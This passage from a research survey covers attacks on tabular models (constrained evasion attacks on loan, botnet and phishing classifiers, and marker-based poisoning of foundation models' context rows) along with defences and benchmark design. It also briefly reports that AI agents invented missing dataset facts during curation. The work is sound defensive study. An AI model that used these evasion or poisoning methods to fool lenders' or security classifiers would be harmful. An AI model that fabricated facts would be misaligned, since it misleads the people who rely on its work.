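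MOEVA starts with a population of copies of the original row, because that row satisfies every constraint. In each generation, it creates new rows by swapping blocks of columns between existing rows, then randomly changes the mutable columns. It discards a candidate early if others beat it on all three scores. Suppose one candidate lowers the default probability to 0.48 but has the wrong instalment, while another reaches only 0.52 but breaks no rule. Neither is better on every score, so both can survive, and a later generation may combine the lower probability with a correct instalment. The search can therefore pass through invalid rows on the way to a valid one.

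MOEVA's drawback is that it is slow. With the usual settings, it creates 100 new rows in each of 100 generations, or 10,000 candidates for every row it attacks. Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD is 75 times faster.

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) therefore combines the two attacks, CAPGD and MOEVA. It runs CAPGD on every row and checks whether the result satisfies the constraints, stays within the budget and fools the model. It then runs MOEVA only on the rows that fail this check. In a comparison that also included a version of Kireev and colleagues' search, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows and only MOEVA succeeded on 953, so neither attack makes the other redundant. CAA is up to five times faster than MOEVA alone, though slightly slower on the botnet data, where the time spent on CAPGD is wasted.

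CAA gives the attacker a great deal of knowledge, including the model's weights and the full list of constraints. An ordinary loan applicant has neither. The 2023 paper by Simonetto and colleagues sets out ten threat models to cover weaker attackers. There are five levels of access:

- the whole model and its training data
- the training data and answers to queries
- the training data only
- part of the training data
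- other data from the same population

Each level comes in two versions, one for attackers who know the constraints and one for those who don't.

### Trees need a different kind of search

CAPGD can't attack gradient-boosted trees because it relies on the slope of the model's score, which is flat between thresholds. MOEVA doesn't use slopes, so it can attack tree models, and Simonetto and colleagues ran it on random forests.

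The search by Kireev and colleagues also works on boosted trees. At each step, it evaluates every affordable row that differs from the current row in one column and picks the one with the largest gain in the model's score per dollar. If the payslip lowers the default probability by 0.02 for $100 and the employer's letter lowers it by 0.04 for $300, the search picks the payslip first. Keeping the 10 or 100 best candidates at each step, instead of only the best, did not noticeably change the success rate.

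However, a search that changes one column at a time may miss two changes that work only together because neither crosses a useful threshold alone. Linked columns are also a problem, because changing the term before the instalment creates an impossible intermediate row.

A successful attack may exist even if a search doesn't find one. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) shows how to find the nearest row that changes a tree model's decision, with a guarantee that no nearer one exists. This is possible because a tree model applies a finite set of tests, such as whether income is below $50,000. If changing only the income leaves every test result the same, the prediction stays the same, so the search doesn't have to try every income.

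Their method turns the trees into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1 and all the rules are linear. It has a 0/1 variable for each question and a variable for each leaf. The rules ensure that:

- the answers are consistent, so an income below $50,000 is also below $80,000
- exactly one leaf is active in each tree, and it matches the answers
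- the active leaves add up to a score on the other side of the decision threshold

The solver then minimises the distance from the original row. It can also minimise the number of changed columns, weighting each column so that a defender can specify how hard it is for the attacker to change.

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding any row with a given prediction is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it quickly for every set of trees. They found the running times acceptable for common models, but they tested the method on handwritten digits, where columns have no relations like the instalment formula. That formula isn't linear, but at a fixed rate of 1% a month, the instalment is proportional to the loan, at $33.21 per $1,000 over 36 months or $22.24 over 60. A solver of this type can handle a choice between two such linear formulas. Kantchelian and colleagues also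 offer a faster approximate search without the guarantee.

### Should a test penalise impossible rows or reject them?

In the benchmarks by Simonetto and colleagues, an attack that produces an invalid row fails, and the row counts as correctly classified, since a real system would reject it.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, take a softer approach. Their open-source tool AURORA keeps implausible rows but gives them less weight. It calculates a typical distance D between the original and altered rows, and a threshold

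T = 2 · (number of categorical columns) + sum of the numerical columns' absolute medians.

An attack with a distance up to T counts in full. Beyond that, if x is the excess D − T, its weight is

1 − 0.9x/T when x is at most T, and T / (20(x − T/2)) when x is larger.

Silva and colleagues tested a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it did so by putting values as high as 247,739 in columns that should contain only 0 or 1. Its distance was 147, against a threshold of 4, so the 81.8% was multiplied by a weight of about 0.0014, which reduced it to 0.12%. A version that rounded the values and kept one category per column changed 42.9% of the predictions, and that figure needed no reduction.

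AURORA combines such results into a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more robust. The model scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case under the unsuitable image attacks, but 65 on average and 13 in the worst case under constrained attacks. Silva and colleagues warn that the wrong attacks can make a model look safe.

The warning is sound, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The constrained set includes an extra attack, A2PM, which alone accounts for the worst-case score of 13. Without A2PM, the worst case in Silva and colleagues' figures is about 56, so the constraints make a difference of 17 points instead of 60.

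The discount also lets some impossible rows through. AURORA adds its penalty for an invalid category only when the distance already exceeds the threshold, so an impossible row close to the original counts in full. AURORA also doesn't check relations between columns, which Silva and colleagues leave for future work, so the loan with the $222 instalment over 36 months would count as a complete success. The discount doesn't apply to the relative loss of accuracy, one of the three parts of the score. The impossible rows from the image attacks still took 27 points off the worst-case score through that part alone.

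It is better to reject a row that breaks a domain constraint, because an instalment either matches the formula or doesn't. A sliding scale is better for rows that are possible but unusual. Rejection depends on the list of rules being correct and the real system enforcing them. If the lender's software never compares the instalment with the term, the impossible row gets through and the attack is valid.

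Rejection, like AURORA's discount, also makes a model look good when the attack is poor. If a benchmark rejected all of HopSkipJump's impossible rows, the CatBoost model would appear almost perfectly robust. Reporting how many attacks ended in an invalid row would show readers whether the model resisted the attack or the attack never produced a usable row.

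## How easily are tabular models fooled by valid attacks?

Most tabular models without a defence are easy to fool, even when every altered row obeys the domain constraints. For four of the five neural networks in TabularBench, an attacker who knows the whole model can turn at least 88% of its correct loan refusals on the Lending Club data into approvals. Training on attacked rows helps some networks a great deal but makes others useless.

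### Similar scores, different robustness

TabularBench was the first broad measurement of how robust tabular models are to valid attacks. It covers 200 or more neural networks across five datasets and five architectures. Simonetto and colleagues attacked them with CAA, their combination of a gradient attack and a genetic search, using a perturbation budget of 0.5. Of the architectures, TabTransformer and TabNet rely on attention, RLN learns how strongly to shrink each weight, STG learns which columns to switch off, and VIME is first trained to restore hidden cells.

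The attacker wants a bad loan approved and gains nothing from having a good one refused. Simonetto and colleagues therefore attacked only one class in each dataset, such as loans that defaulted or phishing URLs. What they call accuracy is the recall on that class, which for the lender is the share of bad loans that the model refuses. On the credit data, recall was:

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
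|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |

STG was the only model to withstand most attacks, but a lender choosing by recall before the attack would have ranked it last and picked TabTransformer. ROC AUC wouldn't have helped either, since it ranged only from 0.709 to 0.722. Across the networks with standard training, the correlation between recall before and after the attack was between 0.03 and 0.22 on four datasets, and never statistically significant.

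The results also depend on the dataset. On botnet traffic, TabNet's recall fell from 96.0% to 0.0%, while recall for TabTransformer and STG did not fall. On phishing URLs, TabTransformer's recall fell from 93.6% to 8.9% and STG's from 93.3% to 58.0%. On survival in intensive care, STG's recall under attack is 50.3% in the main results but 63.8% in the detailed results. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to VIME's.

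The attacks barely affected the malware networks, each of which still recognised at least 93% of malicious programs. Simonetto and colleagues consider this dataset hard to attack because its constraints involve most of its 24,222 columns. The attacker's budget may matter too. Some columns describe which outside functions a program uses, and if these are yes-or-no columns, changing one takes a distance of 1, twice the budget. In that case, the high scores are little evidence that the networks would withstand an attacker who can add a function to a program.

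### Training on attacked rows

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that work well on the worst permitted version of each training row:

minimise over θ the average over training rows of the maximum, over x′ in A(x), of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y).

Finding the true maximum is too slow, so the developer uses an attack to approximate it. In each round, the developer attacks some of the training rows, keeps their original labels, and trains on the altered rows together with untouched ones. The next round needs new attacks because the model has changed. Suppose a past borrower was self-employed and defaulted. The lender would also train the model on a version of that application with a salaried job and a higher income, still labelled as a default. The model then learns to rely less on entries that an applicant can falsify.

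The table above shows how well this worked for TabTransformer and RLN. It also worked on phishing URLs, where STG's recall under attack rose from 58.0% to 90.0% and TabTransformer's from 8.9% to 56.7%.

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training helped in all cases, but their results include exceptions. On the credit data, it reduced STG's recall under attack from 53.6% to 12.1% because the network predicted default less often. The network had not become easier to fool, since about four fifths of the defaults it correctly predicted were still predicted under attack, both before and after adversarial training. Adversarially trained TabNet predicted no defaults at all.

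Although TabTransformer succeeded, its reported precision and recall imply that it refused about 38% of good borrowers after ordinary training and 45% after adversarial training. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many applicants attack the model.

### How a useless model scores 100%

A model can have perfect recall under attack by predicting that every loan applicant will default, because it catches every bad loan and no attack can change its answer. In TabularBench, TabNet did this after adversarial training combined with synthetic rows from a generator called GOGGLE. Its recall was 100% with and without the attack, but its overall accuracy was only 20.1%. Several networks for the intensive care data also gave every patient the same prediction.

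Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Apart from that constant model, the highest recall under attack on the credit data was 81.2%, from an STG network trained adversarially with synthetic rows from another generator, CTGAN. By the same calculation as before, this network rejects about 58% of good borrowers. In a 2024 view of the botnet leaderboard, the STG network with the highest recall under attack scored 98.3%, but about 99% of its alarms are false.

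This problem also affects a more encouraging result, which is that recall with and without an attack had a correlation of 0.70 or more on four datasets after adversarial training. Predicting default more readily raises both figures, even if the network is no better at telling good loans from bad, so the correlation does not by itself show that a lender can find a robust model by looking at ordinary recall. Simonetto and colleagues publish each network's precision and overall accuracy, so readers can check for this.

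### Attacks that ignore the rules, and synthetic training rows

TabularBench also includes an attack that generates rows without enforcing the domain constraints, though invalid rows still count as failed attacks. On the credit data, RLN kept its full recall of 68.3% against this attack, but its recall fell to zero against the attack that enforces the constraints. A lender that tested only with the unconstrained attack would rank RLN above STG and choose a model that misses every positive case under a valid attack.

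Simonetto and colleagues tried six ways of adding synthetic rows to the training data. Five use trained generators, and the sixth, Cutmix, combines half the columns of one row with the remaining columns of another row of the same class. No method was best in every case. With adversarial training, Cutmix gave the most robust network in seven of the 20 combinations of dataset and architecture, and adding no synthetic rows was best in four.

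Adding synthetic rows to the training data could greatly raise or lower recall under attack. On credit data, rows from CTGAN raised the recall of the adversarially trained VIME under attack from 10.4% to 76.8%, but the share of good borrowers it refused also rose, from about 35% to 53%. Rows from GOGGLE lowered RLN's recall under attack from 63.0% to 32.0%. The benefit of synthetic rows was clearer on phishing URLs against an attacker with ten times the usual budget. TabNet's recall there fell to zero after adversarial training alone but stayed above 40% when the training also included synthetic rows.

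### Trees and foundation models under the same attack

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used three of the TabularBench datasets to test two foundation models, XGBoost and a random forest alongside the neural networks. The table gives recall before and after CAA:

| Model | Credit | Phishing URLs | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
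| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost, and all of them did much worse than STG.

Only the genetic search half of CAA can run on the tree models, so their scores may be too high. The random forest's score on the credit data certainly is, because the search missed many altered rows that would have fooled the model. Its recall is 27.5% in the table, but it fell to 6.5% when Djilani and colleagues tested it on altered loans they had built to fool VIME. The foundation models' scores on phishing URLs are also provisional, since they more than halved when the search ran for 200 generations instead of 50.

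Attacks that transfer between models matter because an outsider rarely has access to the lender's own model. Rows built to fool TabPFNv2 lowered XGBoost's recall on the credit data from 67.9% to 32.7%. Rows built to fool VIME lowered it to 10.2%, so a foundation model is not the most effective stand-in, though it is convenient because the attacker doesn't have to train it. Keeping the labelled rows secret helps the lender. TabPFNv2's recall on the credit data was 9.2% when the attacker's copy had exactly the same context, 32.6% when it had other loans from the same source, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the real context.

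The comparison with conventional models is a little uneven. Djilani and colleagues gave the foundation models at most 10,000 labelled rows, while the credit networks could train on about 915,000. They also used a single prediction per row instead of the usual average of several. That made little difference to ordinary accuracy, but they don't report whether averaging makes the models harder to attack.

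Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, tested a newer version, TabPFN-2.5, along with TabICL and XGBoost on two sets of network traffic. They designed their attack using an imitation of the model, a small neural network trained to reproduce its probabilities. As a control, they changed rows at random within the same limits. On one dataset, with the largest changes allowed, the attack altered 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, compared with 26.1% for random changes. On the other dataset, under the same limit, random changes fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so its high failure rate there reflects a general sensitivity to altered inputs.

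Nassiri and colleagues let every column change and enforced no domain constraints, so some of the rows that fooled the models may describe traffic that no network could carry. Their results show that the models' decisions are sensitive to small changes, but not how often valid attacks succeed. A real attacker might succeed far less often.

### What a guarantee for trees covers

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, but for a tree ensemble such a proof is possible by adding up the value of the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree.

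Suppose a model refuses a loan when its score is above 0, which corresponds to a default probability of 50%. For one applicant, the base score is −1.39 and three trees add 0.90, 0.55 and 0.34, for a total of 0.40. The lowest leaf values the applicant can reach through permitted changes are 0.70, 0.45 and 0.34. The score cannot fall below −1.39 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.34 = 0.10, so no permitted change gets the loan approved.

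If the lowest leaf in the second tree held 0.30 instead, the bound would be −0.05, which is inconclusive. That bound may be unreachable, because the lowest leaf in one tree might require an income below $50,000 and the lowest leaf in another an income above $80,000, and no single application can satisfy both. The exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues resolves such cases by searching only consistent combinations of leaves for the nearest row that changes the decision. If that row lies outside the attacker's budget, the refusal is certain to hold.

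A proof of this kind covers one model, one row and one set of permitted changes. It doesn't show that the refusal was correct, and it has to be repeated after the lender retrains the model. Its advantage over an attack is that it still holds when the domain constraints are incomplete. Leaving out the instalment formula, for example, only adds impossible rows to the set, so a proof that covers the larger set also covers the valid rows, while an attack that ignores the formula spends time testing impossible ones.

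Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a more robust boosted model using a form of adversarial training for trees. Before adding each new tree, they expanded the training data with rows that fooled the trees built so far. This did not reduce ordinary accuracy, but they tested it on handwritten digits, not tabular data. Like adversarial training for neural networks, it doesn't guarantee robustness, which still has to be proved for the finished model. Neither TabularBench nor the tests by Djilani and colleagues include such proofs, so the XGBoost scores above show only how many attacks succeeded, and the true worst-case accuracy could be lower.

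### Defending a foundation model through its context

A defender can change the labelled rows in a foundation model's context without changing its weights. Djilani and colleagues call this adversarial in-context learning. They divide the context into five parts and attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as context. They then put the altered rows into the context with their original labels and move to the next part, repeating the cycle up to 20 times. For the lender, the context would include past defaulters with falsified applications, still labelled as defaulters, so a new falsified application would resemble some of them.

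Recall under CAA was:

| Model and defence | Credit | Phishing URLs | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, no defence | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFNv2, adversarial training of the weights | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFNv2, altered context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, adversarial training of the weights | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
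| TabICL, altered context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

Changing the context worked much better than changing the weights, and it lowered TabPFNv2's overall accuracy on the credit data only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.5%. Recall and precision stayed almost the same, so a shift towards refusing everyone can't explain the gain.

The defence needs to be built with a strong attack. When Djilani and colleagues altered the context using only the gradient half of CAA, TabPFNv2's recall on phishing URLs was 94.7% against that gradient attack but 25.9% against full CAA, hardly better than with no defence. Testing against only the gradient attack would have made the defence look successful.

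The best conventional networks are still more robust. On the credit data, an adversarially trained TabTransformer kept a recall of 69.9%. Djilani and colleagues also mention an adversarially trained STG with 81.5%, but their results for that network show 13.4%. The higher figure probably belongs to the version with CTGAN rows, which rejects more than half of good borrowers. The altered context never did as badly as STG or TabNet did on the credit data, which may matter to a lender that can't try many defences.

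### The context as a second target

An attacker may also be able to tamper with the context, a form of poisoning. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, from May 2026, compares the effects of several kinds of damage to the context with the effects of the same damage to XGBoost's training data. In one test, the researchers reversed the labels of the rows closest on average to all the others. Over 49 datasets, TabPFNv2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 82.8% and XGBoost's from 82.8% to 78.2%. TabICLv2 also stayed ahead of XGBoost on a set of 24 datasets.

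Replacing each value with its rank in the column did more harm, cutting TabPFNv2's accuracy by almost 10 points and XGBoost's by about 9. The remaining difference between those two could be chance. TabICLv2 and XGBoost both ended up at 78.7%. Mitra lost only 0.4 points, because it first converts values to a similar form. XGBoost's loss is surprising, since trees depend only on the order of the values and changing every row in the same way should hardly affect them. The labelled rows and the new rows probably ended up on different scales, which a faulty data pipeline could cause as easily as an attacker could. None of these tests checks whether the altered rows obey domain constraints.

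Nassiri and colleagues compared attackers with different powers over a context of 2,000 rows of network traffic. The most effective attacker could add an artificial marker to a few rows and label them as harmless. With ten such rows, TabPFN-2.5 accepted 95.9% of malicious traffic carrying the same marker on one dataset, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. Accuracy on unmarked traffic hardly changed, so routine monitoring would not have revealed the problem. Reversing labels without adding a marker was much less effective. With 20% of labels reversed, the highest rate tested, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate and TabICL 88.2%.

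The weakest attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context. Nassiri and colleagues filled up to 20% of the context with rows that closely resembled the opposite class, and found no systematic loss of accuracy, even on the most difficult test rows. This is reassuring for a lender whose records are accurate but might be a biased selection. However, the experiment tested only one way of choosing rows, on two datasets where every model was already more than 99% accurate. Harder tasks such as credit, where many similar applicants have different outcomes, could be more sensitive.

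XGBoost was immune to the marker and the reversed labels in these tests, but only because Nassiri and colleagues trained it on clean rows. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained conventional models on the tampered rows too. The attack replaced one row of the context with a copy of the row to be predicted, carrying the wrong label. Over 30 datasets, this reversed the following shares of predictions that had been correct:

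| Model | Predictions reversed by one false row |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65% |
| TabICLv2 | 53% |
| CatBoost | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Three false rows reversed 97% of TabPFN-3.5's predictions and 94% of TabICLv2's. A copy with the correct label did almost no harm, which shows that the false label caused the reversals. Predictions on credit data were harder to reverse with one false row. On one credit dataset, a single false row reversed 15% of TabPFN-3.5's correct predictions and 3% of TabICLv2's, but three reversed 73% and 90%.

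A single false row in TabPFN-3.5's context usually doesn't outweigh all the other rows. When one reversed a prediction, it received 31% of the weight on average. The total weight on genuine rows of the wrong class also rose, from 11% to 45%, and together with the false row they made up a majority. Alparslan argues that the model's inference is correct but based on forged data, so the remedy is to protect the context data from tampering.

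The main difference between a foundation model and a trained one is when a false row takes effect. A false row in a training file has no effect until the lender retrains the model. If a foundation model reads its context directly from a working database, the row affects the next prediction, and someone could delete it afterwards. Alparslan therefore recommends restricting who can write to the source of the context, recording which rows each prediction used, and checking the context before every prediction. In the experiment, a search for exact duplicates of the new row found every false copy and raised an alarm for about 2% of ordinary rows. The search would miss a false row that was only similar to the new row, and the study did not test how well such rows work.

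## How should a fair benchmark choose, split and prepare its data?

Which tabular model looks most robust often depends on decisions researchers make before training: which tables to include, which rows to use for tuning and testing, how to encode the cells, and how much compute to give each model. The best evidence on these decisions comes from *Beyond IID*, which reran parts of its BeyondArena benchmark with one decision changed at a time and measured how far the model rankings moved.

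### Choosing the tables

BeyondArena started with 1,128 candidate datasets and kept 142, or 12.6%. The candidates came from 21 earlier benchmark studies and public repositories such as UCI, OpenML and Kaggle. To qualify, a dataset needed at least 100 training rows, a task its publishers had meant for prediction, a realistic use for a tabular model, and no obvious ethical problem. No two datasets could come from the same original source.

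Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or had never been prediction tasks. Duplicates can be hard to spot because people upload old tables under new names without crediting the source. The curators suspect that Kaggle's upvotes and medals encourage this. If a benchmark includes the same table twice, that table counts double in every average. The curators also rejected tables in which earlier processing had leaked information about the test rows, and tasks on which all untuned models got the same score. On one table, about steel annealing, every model was perfectly accurate.

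Several of these criteria require judgement. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed 51% of them. The curators tried using AI agents for this work, but the repositories often lacked the necessary facts and the agents made them up. The curators published their reasoning for each dataset, so others can dispute specific choices.

The choice of tables can change which model wins. *Beyond IID* compares 49 datasets from TabArena, an earlier benchmark of randomly split tables, with 20 new ones that would also have met TabArena's limits on size and type. Foundation models led on the TabArena datasets, but RealMLP, a neural network, beat them on the new ones. Several of the new tables are larger, have more columns, or have categorical columns with many distinct values, which probably explains the difference. Benchmark builders should therefore report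 results separately for each kind of table.

A benchmark also needs enough datasets for each type of split. BeyondArena has 103 datasets with random splits, 21 with temporal splits and 18 with grouped splits. It compares 27 methods, or 351 pairs, counting default, tuned and ensembled versions separately. On the random splits, 265 pairs differed significantly, but on the grouped splits only 18 pairs did.

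### Should every shift in the benchmark do harm?

TableShift includes only tasks on which tuned models lost accuracy. Besides inflating the average loss, this kind of selection can bias the comparison between models, as these invented shift gaps show:

| | Florida | Georgia | Utah | Maine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −8 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Model B | 0 | −8 | −6 | 0 | −3.5 |

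The two models are equally robust. But if a benchmark builder keeps only the states where model A lost accuracy, Florida and Utah, the averages become −7 for model A and −3 for model B. TableShift used XGBoost and LightGBM to look for accuracy losses when choosing its tasks, so the selection may slightly favour CatBoost and the neural networks. Measuring that advantage would require results for the rejected tasks.

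A benchmark with only harmful shifts also can't show how much harm a remedy does when the shift is harmless. Correcting for a new default rate, for example, can make accurate predictions worse. It is better to choose splits that a real user would face, before running any model, and to keep those that turn out to be harmless. BeyondArena largely did this, choosing each split to fit the application without requiring that it lower performance. Researchers who study remedies can still report the harmful shifts separately, as long as they identify them with a model that isn't in the comparison.

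### Setting aside the test rows

Researchers have long known that a random split flatters some models on data that change over time. To see whether the same happens with groups, *Beyond IID* took two grouped datasets and tested six models on both a grouped and a random split. It compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation,

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

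which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

One dataset, musk, contains several shapes of each molecule, and the task is to predict whether the molecule smells of musk. With a random split, almost every model reached an error of zero, presumably because the training set contained other shapes of the same molecules. The rank correlation with the grouped split was 0.60, so the two splits ranked about one pair of models in five in the opposite order. The other dataset covers the running times of algorithms. The random split also made this task much easier, and the correlation was 0.49, or about one pair in four. Two datasets are too few to show how often this happens, but the lender has the same problem if one customer's loans fall on both sides of the split.

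For temporal splits, BeyondArena's curators checked that each column would have been available at prediction time. A column of late fees collected on a loan would fail this check, because the lender doesn't have it when the application arrives.

Loan outcomes need the same check. Nobody knows in January 2023 whether a 36-month loan issued a month earlier will be repaid in full. A model that trains on that loan's final outcome and then predicts loans from January 2023 is using information that wasn't available yet. Keeping only loans that had finished by then would skew the training data, because the recent ones among them are all defaults or early repayments. The lender can instead predict default within 12 months of issue and leave 12 months between the last training loan and the first test loan. Cai and Ye's results on training lag suggest that this gap will reduce accuracy to some extent,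 but the lender would face the same delay in real use.

A single split can mislead, particularly with few rows. BeyondArena uses up to 60 splits for its smallest datasets. Using one split per dataset reproduced the overall ranking, but it changed the models' win rates by more than 20 percentage points on several datasets. A reduced version of the benchmark, which uses more splits on datasets with unstable rankings, keeps the average change below 10 points on every dataset with about a fifth of the full benchmark's compute. The lender cares only about its own dataset, so it should test on several splits.

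### Choosing settings without seeing the answers

Every model has settings to choose, and the rows used to choose them pass on information about the test population:

| Validation rows | What the lender learns from them | When it has them |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back loans from the training states | Which settings suit the old population | Always |
| Loans from one training state at a time, with the model trained on the others | Which settings carry over to an unfamiliar state | If it has several states |
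| Loans from Florida | Which settings suit Florida | Once some Florida outcomes are known |

Gardner and colleagues used random validation rows for TableShift, but these may favour settings that let the model memorise details such as which customers default.

*Beyond IID* tested this on its grouped and temporal datasets by comparing random validation rows with validation rows separated in the same way as the test rows. A linear model and LightGBM did clearly better with matching validation rows, while extremely randomised trees hardly changed. The three models stayed in the same order overall, but the tuned and ensembled randomised trees beat default LightGBM only with random validation. The test covered only these three models and one test split per dataset.

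Matching validation is therefore the better default, though it assumes that Florida differs from the old states in roughly the way those states differ from one another. It is impossible when all the training rows come from a single domain, as in some of TableShift's tasks.

Tuning on rows from the new population can help a lot, as Liu and colleagues found with Puerto Rico. A fair benchmark can allow it if every model gets the same rows and the results appear in a separate table. The tuning rows must not count towards the final score. Suppose a lender tries 100 settings on 500 Florida loans, and each setting has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the 100 would appear to be about 84.5% accurate. In practice the models share many mistakes, so the inflation is smaller, but it is still larger for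 a method with more settings to try.

On small tables, the validation procedure affects model performance even when the data is split randomly. For datasets with at most 500 training rows, BeyondArena divides the training data into five parts, validates on each in turn, and repeats this with five different divisions. All four models tested did better this way than with a single division into eight parts, and RealMLP gained the most.

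Once a lender has chosen the settings, the validation rows should also inform the final predictions. BeyondArena trains a conventional model once for each validation part and averages the resulting models, so that every labelled row contributes. A foundation model receives all the labelled rows as context. If only one of two models learned from the newest loans, the difference in their results could come from the data rather than the models.

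### Codes, blanks and group names

Data from a new population often contain categories that the training data lack. Suppose a program numbers the training states alphabetically, so that Nevada is 0, Ohio is 1 and Texas is 2. If it numbers the Florida test file separately, Florida also becomes 0, and the model treats every applicant in that file as if they were from Nevada. The benchmark should take its list of codes from the training rows and reserve one code for any new category. *Beyond IID* mentions adjusting its models to handle unseen categories but doesn't compare ways to do it, so its results don't show how much the choice matters.

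Datasets sometimes record missing values as ordinary numbers. BeyondArena replaced codes such as 999 and −1 with explicit blanks wherever the documentation made their meaning clear. In a column for months since the last late payment, for example, 999 might mean that the applicant has never paid late. A decision tree can separate those applicants with one threshold. But if the real values run from 0 to 120 and a neural network's inputs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, the 999s compress all the real values into the bottom eighth of the range. Replacing 999 with a blank fixes the scale but mixes applicants who never paid late with those whose history is unknown, so the dataset needs a yes-or-no column to distinguish them.

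Any average or scale used in preparation should also come from the training rows alone. For attack tests, the benchmark has to be able to convert rows back to their original units to check the domain constraints.

Of the preparation steps that *Beyond IID* tested, keeping or dropping the column that identifies the group changed the model ranking most. On tables where each row has its own label, the rankings of seven untuned models with and without the column had a correlation of 0.43, with 6 of the 21 pairs of models changing order. Dropping the column, as BeyondArena usually does, helped five of the seven models, but TabPFN-2.6 did much better with it.

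No single rule for this column is fair to every model. BeyondArena recommends treating such preparation as one more setting to tune. In the loan example, the lender could try both versions with each model and keep whichever did better on branches left out of training. Tuning this setting for every model would also show how much of TabPFN-3.5's lead on smaller grouped tables comes from the column.

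Where a whole group shares one label, such as a customer marked as fraudulent, BeyondArena replaces the group's name with 50 summaries of its rows, such as the average payment. This hardly changed the ranking (the rank correlation was 0.81, with 2 of the 21 pairs reversed), but it requires all of a new customer's rows to be available before the model makes a prediction. A bank can meet that condition when it reviews last month's transactions, but not when it has to stop the first fraudulent payment.

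### How much tuning should each model get?

BeyondArena tunes its conventional models but not the foundation models. The table gives Elo ratings over the whole benchmark, on which a default XGBoost scores 1,000:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Training seconds per 1,000 rows, default → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1,056 | 1,202 | 1,283 | 43 → 1,317 |
| CatBoost | 1,139 | 1,189 | 1,208 | 14 → 426 |
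| LightGBM | 991 | 1,149 | 1,188 | 3 → 163 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,224 | – | – | 25 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,205 | – | – | 11 |

With default settings, TabPFN-2.6 ranks first and RealMLP is far behind. After tuning and ensembling, RealMLP ranks first, although its confidence interval overlaps with TabPFN-2.6's. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first is relevant to a lender that wants a model the same day, and the second to one that can train RealMLP for 52 times as long as TabPFN-2.6.

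Neither comparison gives the models equal budgets. The tuned RealMLP had far more computing time than the foundation models, which did not get the same hours for tuning, fine-tuning or ensembling. But TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 had a longer time limit of up to 12 hours, because they needed longer on large tables. The conventional models had four hours for each setting and training set, plus an hour for predictions. The four-hour limit had little effect, since only 31 of 785,208 runs exceeded it. The foundation models and neural networks also ran on GPUs and the trees on CPUs, so even equal hours would not have cost the same.

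Gardner and colleagues gave every method 100 tuning attempts, but the budgets weren't equal, because one attempt takes much longer for some models than for others. It would be fairer to give each model family the same amount of money or machine time and let its developers spend it however they like. Prediction should count towards the total, since its speed also varies. Predicting 1,000 rows took 2.4 seconds with TabPFN-2.6, 1.1 with the CatBoost ensemble and 14.5 with the RealMLP ensemble. Default scores are also worth reporting, since many users never tune their models.

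Such a budget doesn't count the work developers did before the comparison. A company can design its pretraining around weaknesses that a public benchmark exposed, as Prior Labs did for TabPFN-3.5. The only reliable way to check for that advantage is to test on new tables.

### Has the model already seen the test table?

A model pretrained on real data may have already seen the test rows and their labels. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by giving them part of a table and asking for the next row or a missing value. Both models could reproduce the first rows of all six popular tables tested, including Adult and Titanic, and rows from elsewhere in four of them. The researchers found no memorised rows from five newer or less accessible tables.

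They then renamed the columns, recoded the categories and rounded the numbers, which leaves the prediction task essentially the same. GPT-4's average accuracy on five memorised tables fell from 89% to 83%, and Titanic accounted for half the drop. Its accuracy on the newer tables did not fall in this way, so the loss of detail is unlikely to have caused the drop.

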